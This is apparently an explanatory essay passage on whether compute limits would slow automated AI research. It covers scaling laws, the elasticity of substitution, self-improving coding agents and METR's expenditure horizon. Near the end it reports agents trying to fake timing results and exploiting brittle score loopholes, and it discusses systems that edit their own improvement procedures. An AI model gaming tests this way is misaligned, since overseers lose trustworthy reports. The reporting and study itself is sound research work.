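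Researchers can also save compute by stopping weak runs early. Suppose a researcher trains 16 candidates for a sixteenth of the full length, keeps the better half and doubles their total training, and repeats this until one candidate has finished. The search uses as much compute as three full runs, instead of the 16 needed to train every candidate to the end. But this works only if the early ranking resembles the final one. A candidate that improves slowly at first and later overtakes the others would be among the first dropped.

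### When small trials mislead

Extrapolating from small experiments led to a well-known error in planning large models. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used a scaling law to find the best balance and concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found instead that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate.

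The formulas in Gundlach and colleagues show how much compute the mistake would waste. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The 2022 formula gives 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens. If the 2022 formula is correct, the larger model reaches a loss of 2.22 and the smaller one reaches 2.12. Following the 2022 formula, a developer could have reached 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute, so following the 2020 rule would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the compute.

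Near 10^19 FLOP, the same formulas give almost equal results for both rules. A developer who compared the rules only at that scale would have seen no reason to switch, however many trials it ran. Later researchers traced the 2020 error partly to the models' small size and partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters and set up the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most progress in pretraining has depended on scale in this way. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the Gundlach result as algorithmic efficiency growing about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale (the scale of the largest current models). The latest version of the Gundlach paper gives somewhat lower figures. Efficiency along the frontier rose about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, or 3,360-fold in total. At a constant 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only about 20-fold,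 or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Almost nine-tenths of the frontier gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from switching to Transformers and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

The frontier figures are extrapolated from very small models, so they have the wide error already described. They also leave out much of the work on better training data. But the direct measurements show the same trend. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within a fairly narrow range of performance.

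If this account is right, part of the apparent steady flow of discoveries is the growing value of a few old ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind as compute grows, but doesn't rise at all when compared with a standard Transformer. Because the design never changes, the whole apparent gain comes from using more compute.

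*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds cases where small trials could mislead. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat its benefit as a constant factor of two, but two other studies have estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ, but both studies found that the benefit grows with compute.

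Small trials can also make a change look better than it is. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute, training on unfiltered data worked best. A developer that tested filtering only on small models would have adopted it and made its largest model worse.

Small-scale experiments may reveal little about what reinforcement learning would do for a large model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so a model too weak to solve any of the problems has nothing to strengthen. Forethought considers it likely that this kind of training depends strongly on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

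Apart from the problem of scale, cheap trials can mislead when they test changes one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined change gave only 7.9-fold. Two changes may solve the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place. Developers therefore have to test combinations as well as single changes, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of changes.

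Testing a change therefore takes more compute than the smallest experiments use. One small test would be enough to measure a change that multiplied efficiency by the same factor at every scale. When the factor varies, the developer needs tests at several scales to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks, and the larger tests use most of the compute. The laboratory in the earlier example has 1,000,000 GPU-hours a month, enough for 1,000 trials of 1,000 GPU-hours each. If every promising change also needed a check at 100,000 GPU-hours, the laboratory could check at most ten a month, even if it ran no small trials.

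However, more compute can make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would clearly outperform an LSTM, so researchers would need less skill to notice it. In that case, a larger budget allows more trials, and each large trial is also more likely to reveal an important improvement.

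### Why past methods may have favoured large scale

If past efficiency gains at the frontier depended on growing compute, they are a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve once compute stopped growing. The slower rate of progress at a constant scale seems a better guide. Forethought notes that progress could also be faster than that, because today's largest computers may have made possible a set of improvements that researchers have barely explored and would then be free to explore.

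Cunningham and colleagues offer another reason for caution, which is that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them. They expected compute to keep growing, so a method that helped only small models had little commercial value. If this explanation is right, progress at small scale was slow because of what researchers chose to work on, and they might have found more small-scale improvements if compute had been fixed.

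The choice between these explanations matters most in an extreme case, for which Cunningham and colleagues give a formula. Capability equals compute multiplied by either the level of algorithms or the level of compute, whichever is lower. If both levels are 10, capability is 100, and doubling the level of algorithms to 20 changes nothing until compute grows too. While compute was growing, an observer would see algorithms and capability rise together, and might wrongly conclude that better algorithms alone would be enough. But if researchers deliberately developed those algorithms for larger computers, the algorithms' failure to help at a fixed scale is weak evidence of what a search for fixed-scale improvements would have found.

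The 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 somewhat supports the explanation based on researchers' choices, because GPT-2's performance is a fixed and, by current standards, modest target. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs did not contribute to this gain. When Gundlach and colleagues tested later changes to the Transformer together at small scale, efficiency improved by only about 1.3-fold. Progress at a fixed target can evidently be much faster than those tests suggest.

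The two results measure slightly different things, though. Training time also falls when software makes better use of the chips, which doesn't reduce the number of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in data. The GPT-2 record therefore shows that developers can make rapid gains without moving to larger models, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better learning methods.

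## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

A company that automated its AI research would have far more thinking available but no more chips. The speed of its research would depend on how well extra thinking could make up for experiments it didn't have the chips to run. If every idea eventually needed a large run, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

### A production function for research

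Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A common choice for AI research has two inputs:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour, the thinking that people or AI systems put into research. γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. The formula assumes that σ is the same for any amounts of K and L. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

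Suppose K and L both start at 1, so effort is also 1, and then only L grows. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term with L shrinks towards zero as L increases. Effort can therefore never exceed γ^(σ/(σ−1)). With γ = 0.5, this ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2 at σ = 0.5, and 0.5^(−4) = 16 at σ = 0.8. Effort has no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

| σ (with γ = 0.5) | Effort with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
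|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

The value of σ hardly matters when labour doubles, but it matters a lot when labour grows a hundredfold. This makes σ hard to measure, because ordinary companies rarely change their mix of inputs that much.

### When automated research would explode

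Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this function to work out when automated research would lead to explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, algorithms improve at this rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. φ describes how past progress affects the search for the next improvement. λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. Once AI systems can do everything human researchers do, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so L grows with A. Growth is then explosive under these conditions:

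- if σ is below 1, when φ > 1
- if σ equals 1, when φ + (1−γ)λ > 1
- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ > 1

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Growth can then keep accelerating only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

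Suppose, for illustration, that φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.3 and growth explodes. If σ equals 1, the sum is 0.9 and growth doesn't explode. If σ is below 1, only φ counts, and 0.5 is far too low for growth to explode.

Even without a ceiling, fixed compute can prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If σ is 1 and the companies divide their money efficiently, the weight on extra labour equals labour's share of spending, which is the remaining third. This cuts their central estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, which puts all of them below the level that an explosion requires.

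The conditions describe what happens in the long run, so a very large speed-up is still possible if they aren't met. With σ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, for example, research effort is capped at 512 times its starting level.

### Estimating σ from company data

When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on σ. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher doubles when σ is 1 and quadruples when σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ by comparing relative prices with the ratio of research compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

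When Whitfill and Wu used raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning those close in size to its largest training runs. They calculated this by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would add nothing.

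The estimates diverge because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, wages took a shrinking share of research spending. In the raw-compute model, this means the companies were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if the inputs were substitutes. In the frontier-experiment model, they were spending a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising, which makes sense if they couldn't do without it.

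Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data:

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but in the raw-compute model 2.58 is above the threshold of σ = 1 and 0.89 is below it. By their own conditions, a σ of 0.89 would make an explosion implausible. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is also compatible with σ = 1. If γ is 0.5, the ceiling at σ = 0.89 is more than 300 times the starting level, so a σ slightly below 1 would hardly limit research for a long time.

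### How far to trust the data

The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct measurements, so they assumed research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. They took the ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This fits poorly with later estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs. Whitfill and Wu calculated training compute from released models, so by those estimates OpenAI's research compute would be up to nine times its training compute, instead of a third of it. Their figure for research compute could therefore be as much as 27 times too low.

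An error of that size would not affect the results if it were the same everywhere, because the method uses only changes in the ratio of compute to staff. But a change over time in the ratio of research compute to training compute would distort the results. That ratio rose for the developers of Olmo 3, whose development work took a larger share of compute than it had for an earlier family of models. If it also rose at the four companies while chips became cheaper, the true σ in the raw-compute model would be higher than 2.58.

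The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier-experiment model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this in effect fixes one of the two inputs and could make the estimate badly wrong. The only evidence of how companies respond to prices is then changes in staff numbers, and those numbers include operations and product staff.

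Whitfill and Wu mention one reason to doubt the raw-compute model. If it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. But this test also depends on the assumed ratio. They calculated research compute by dividing training compute by three, so they were partly using a number to explain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

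Evidence about past discoveries gives some support to the frontier-experiment model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature review and small-scale tests by a University of Chicago team. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. But this may be because researchers in this period were looking for methods suited to large scale.

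### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI researchers had cited a 2014 estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With γ = 0.5, that estimate would limit AI research to about five times its present speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson says economic estimates range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which implies maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's.

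Davidson thinks these estimates reveal little about AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because companies need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, though they might need experiments to learn which reorganisation works.

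Economic studies also count workers without measuring how much it would help if those workers were better or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is right, and better researchers count simply as more labour, σ can't be as low as 0.5, because then more labour could at most double the pace of progress.

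Models are beginning to treat gains in AI efficiency and capability separately. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research work, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper leaves the role of experimental compute to future research, so it doesn't settle whether smarter researchers would need fewer trials.

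Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, reports that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A laboratory could therefore run 44 such experiments with the compute that one used to take. Eth and Davidson argue that similar gains could keep speeding up both experiments and training runs with a fixed number of chips.

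This works only if researchers can keep learning from systems at the old level. Chan and colleagues point out that in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment model, more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, because they help research and training equally. Suppose a useful experiment has to use 1 per cent as much compute as the largest training run. When efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips, but an experiment at 1 per cent of that scale still takes as many chips as before. It could run more experiments only by testing ideas on relatively smaller models or by delaying the more capable model.

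Davidson has two answers to this objection. The first is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. The second is that progress in algorithms should already have slowed if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, but it has not. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade.

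The historical argument counts against a σ close to zero, since research effort would then have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is less persuasive against a weaker bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly in the same period and could have made up for part of the loss. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using old discoveries at larger scale, growing compute could also have hidden a slowdown in new discoveries.

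### How high the ceiling could be

Davidson also judges σ by the ceiling it implies on how much unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress. He finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts any below 30, because these researchers could optimise every part of the system, design better experiments, stop bad ones early and do more with small models. After talking to AI researchers about these possibilities, he concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

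This conclusion depends on Davidson's assumption that γ is 0.5, which puts the ceiling at about 32 when σ is 0.83. If γ is two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of spending, the ceiling at the same σ is only about eight. Davidson could keep his judgement about the maximum speed by choosing a higher σ, but he would then be deriving σ from that judgement instead of estimating it independently. He accepts that a sceptic could maintain that the maximum speed is low.

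His last argument is that developers need only one method of improving AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as writing better software to help a model use tools or finding a way for models to generate useful training data. Each method has its own σ, and developers would use the method with the most favourable σ. However, that method would also have to keep producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses chips at 50 per cent efficiency, which no amount of thinking can make more than twice as efficient.

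Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't slow an explosion much while cognitive labour was 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. His formula supports this at the lower end of the range, where ten times the labour gives an effort of 2.8 at σ = 0.83 and 3.2 at σ = 1. With a thousand times the labour, effort is about 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1, a threefold difference.

He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion with no additional hardware at 10 to 40 per cent, though he calls the numbers very tentative. By such an explosion he means software progress in less than a year equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 100,000.

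In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, and not only on compute. This could limit the value of extra researchers even if compute and labour were good substitutes.

### Experiments that could measure the trade-off

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on existing data would add little. The number of published papers is a poor measure of research effort because ideas spread between fields. The Transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Data from AI companies have a similar problem, since the companies also use academic research. The economic models were built for economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and most represent progress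 as an increase in the number of AI researchers rather than in how smart they are.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each innovates. Random assignment would solve a problem with company data, where the most promising teams may receive the most compute and would have done well anyway. They also want to test how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones.

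Such tests are also limited, because only a developer with enough compute for a frontier training run can check whether an algorithm works at that scale. Ho and Whitfill warn that researchers could still interpret good experimental data with a flawed model, and they doubt that experiments will fully resolve the question.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI systems in place of some of the human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answer about doubling both would help distinguish a shortage of one input from the losses that occur when more people work at once.

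But such a survey would reveal σ only if managers guessed very accurately. With γ = 0.5 and no losses from working in parallel, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58, a difference few managers could detect. The difference would be much larger if the number of researchers rose tenfold, with effort rising 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold respectively, but managers have less experience of changes that large.

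An experiment could vary the amount of thinking AI systems do by a factor of 100 while keeping experimental compute fixed. This would measure how well current systems can replace experiments with thinking, but later systems with better judgement might do so more easily. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised experiments among the data they wanted from AI companies, and Chan and colleagues described the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

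## What automated research systems achieve for each trial

Nobody has yet published a randomised experiment on research compute, but automated research systems provide some of the same information. In these systems, an AI proposes changes to a program, a second program scores each version, and the records show how much improvement a given number of trials produced.

### An agent that edits its own code

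The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive. A language model reads the log of a task that agent failed and suggests one improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

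One run produced 80 new agents and took about two weeks. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and the best solved 50 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Testing was expensive, so Zhang and colleagues did it in stages. In the SWE-bench run, each new agent first attempted ten tasks. About half had lost the ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. The rest attempted 50 more tasks, and only the strongest went on to another 140. Testing all 80 agents on all 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts, but the first two stages took about 2,850.

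The savings made the scores less reliable. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38 per cent, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores commonly produces such a gap, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks used in the search, so they may be somewhat too high.

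Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

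The third row is the most informative about recursive self-improvement. When the original agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when improved agents made changes too. Self-improvement therefore accounts for about a third of the gain. It may matter more in longer runs, because progress without it tapered off quickly.

The system improved how the agent used its language model but never changed the model itself. For example, it let the agent edit particular lines instead of whole files, or make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues left training a new model to future work because it takes so much compute. Excluding training, the most expensive part of AI development, helped keep their trials affordable.

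Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. But when Zhang and colleagues switched the agent developed on Polyglot to either of two Claude models, it scored only about one point higher than the starting agent. A developer might therefore have to repeat part of the search for each new model.

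In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are.

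### Searches for faster training and new designs

Google's AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to other programs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites Google's report that AlphaEvolve sped up a key piece of the training code for Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent. Total training time fell by only about 1 per cent, as we would expect if that piece took up about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute.

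AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But a 1 per cent saving is tiny compared with the yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the same piece of code can't keep getting 23 per cent faster.

Cunningham and Shetty give fuller figures for autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His agent edited the code that trains a small language model and tested each change with a training run of about five minutes on one H100 chip. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11 per cent. In the trial-cost formula, that is a success rate of about one in 35 and a gain of about half a per cent per success. At the chip prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, the experiments would have cost less than $150, excluding the cost of running the agent.

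Karpathy said the gains were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Most came from adjusting existing settings. The agent also changed the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Any gain from a different seed may just be luck and may not help any other model.

ASI-Arch searches for new neural network designs, and its developers claim that the number of architectural discoveries grows with the compute used. That growth would not show that the system gets better at research, because if a fixed share of trials succeeds, twice as many trials will produce twice as many discoveries. A count of discoveries also doesn't measure how useful each one is or whether it still helps in a much larger model.

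### METR's expenditure horizon

A large improvement can be a poor result if it cost too much. In July 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, proposed a measure that includes cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Over 82 records, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

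To estimate the cost of improvements made by people, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records. The contributors estimated that six of these records had together taken 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and adjusted those estimates to match the interviews. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

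METR then started six AI models from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each model had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 came second, with a horizon of $2,300 and an improvement of about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4 per cent.

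GPT-5.5 tested about 650 variants, nearly as many as Karpathy's agent, but achieved less than a tenth of the gain. Much of the difference is probably due to the starting points, since GPT-5.5 started from NanoGPT code that dozens of people had already spent two years improving.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They replaced many experiments with thinking, for example by examining the trained model for anomalies before deciding what to test. They still spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

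METR attributes the high cost partly to its own set-up, which gave agents constant access to all the chips, but doubts that a more efficient set-up would change the horizons much. Its other calculations support this. If agents cost a quarter as much, comparing them with people at $2,500 per 1 per cent would be equivalent to comparing today's agents with people at $10,000 and dividing every amount by four. METR estimates Opus 4.8's horizon in the $10,000 case at $14,400, and a quarter of that is $3,600, slightly more than the original $3,300.

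The horizon is much more sensitive to the estimated cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for a 1 per cent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 and GPT-5.5's to $160, which reverses their order. METR based its estimate on two interviews and a language model's guesses, and calls it highly uncertain.

The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that METR didn't test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. METR also measured only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do better than either alone.

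The human record also gives some evidence on whether improvements get harder to find. The cost of each 1 per cent improvement stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors said good ideas were becoming scarcer, but their skills and tools had improved enough to compensate. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. Very early improvements had cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, though most came from copying or adapting techniques that other researchers had already paid to develop.

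### Why automated gains flatten

Cunningham and Shetty explain the pattern of fast gains followed by slow ones by comparing research to picking apples. An agent is like a robot that picks quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Once it has picked the low apples, running it for longer achieves almost nothing. Their formula is:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

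λ is the share of improvements the agent is able to find. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can find 20 per cent of the improvements and works ten times as fast as people for the same money, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000:

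| Spending | Share found by people alone | Share found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 13% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 17% |
| $3,000 | 26% | 19% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 20% |

The agent's expenditure horizon, where the two columns would be equal, is about $1,840. But a sensible laboratory would switch to people after about $810, because from then on it would find more by spending the next dollar on people than on the agent.

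The model predicts that two runs of an agent won't achieve twice as much as one, because both look for the same easy improvements. It also predicts that each new generation of agents will bring a one-off jump in progress rather than a permanently faster rate. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because new AI models appear often and human discoveries open up further improvements for agents to find.

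METR's results only partly fit the model. The older agents soon stopped improving, but the newer ones gained a roughly constant amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. This is a steep slowdown, whereas the formula implies a fixed ceiling. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the cost of experiments and treat progress as depending only on thinking. An agent's gains could also flatten because the remaining improvements are too small for it to distinguish from noise.

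To model recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot grow taller with each apple picked. Without further human work, progress continues only if f(λ) × β > 1, where f(λ) is the density of apples just above the robot's current reach and β is how much each picked apple adds to its height. If these apples, which represent possible improvements, are too sparse, the robot stops growing, however quickly it picks. The condition is hard to check because nobody knows how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents.

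### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a similar task. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give the number of trials or their cost.

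The 52-fold speed-up is probably so much larger than the 1.5 per cent on NanoGPT mainly because the starting code left more room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the size of its speed-up depends on the starting code and doesn't measure how much faster real training would become. The comparison between its models is more useful, since they all attempted the same task. It shows that agents became much better within a year at finding the improvements that ordinary code leaves open. The agents METR tested made little improvement to code that experts had already optimised.

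### How cheap, fast and faithful the test is

Agents do best when a test takes minutes. A NanoGPT run of 86 seconds on eight chips uses about 0.2 GPU-hours. METR told its agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, which take about 1.5 GPU-hours, and its own checks used at least 40 runs, or nearly 8 GPU-hours. That much repetition is practical for a tiny model. But METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it is clear how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model. Cunningham and Shetty likewise expect pretraining to be harder for agents to improve than things they can test cheaply, such as the instructions and tools given to a finished model.

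A test that takes little compute is useful only if a better score means a better system. Muon, a training method that a person invented for the NanoGPT contest, sped up training there by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. So improvements found in the contest can matter at large scale. But changes that work nowhere else can also improve the score. One agent gained half a per cent by freezing part of the network when the loss was almost at the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected this as brittle. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", and judged that acceptable changes made up about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

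In early versions of METR's task, agents tried to fake the result, so METR took control of the timer and calculated the loss itself. Agents get better at finding such loopholes as they become more capable, so developers may have to spend more on making tests reliable.

The score also differed from the real goal in an AI safety project that Anthropic describes. Its agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share of a performance gap that it closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result came from small models and didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a developer would still need large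 trials to find a method that works in its products.

Many research questions have no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents open-ended questions from existing research projects. The agents did the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected the results. Expert review is slow and expensive, so an agent can't use it hundreds of times to correct its mistakes, as it can when the score is a training time. The agent has to judge for itself which experiments are worth running and what they show.

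Anthropic has tested a small part of that judgement. It had its models suggest what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had pursued an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models with this record could save researchers some wasted trials, but if they made every choice, they would often replace a good experiment with a worse one.

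## Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration

AI systems already find some improvements to the software that trains and runs them. But improvements tend to get harder to find. Without more people or chips, progress can therefore accelerate only if each improvement adds enough research effort to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

### The core feedback loop

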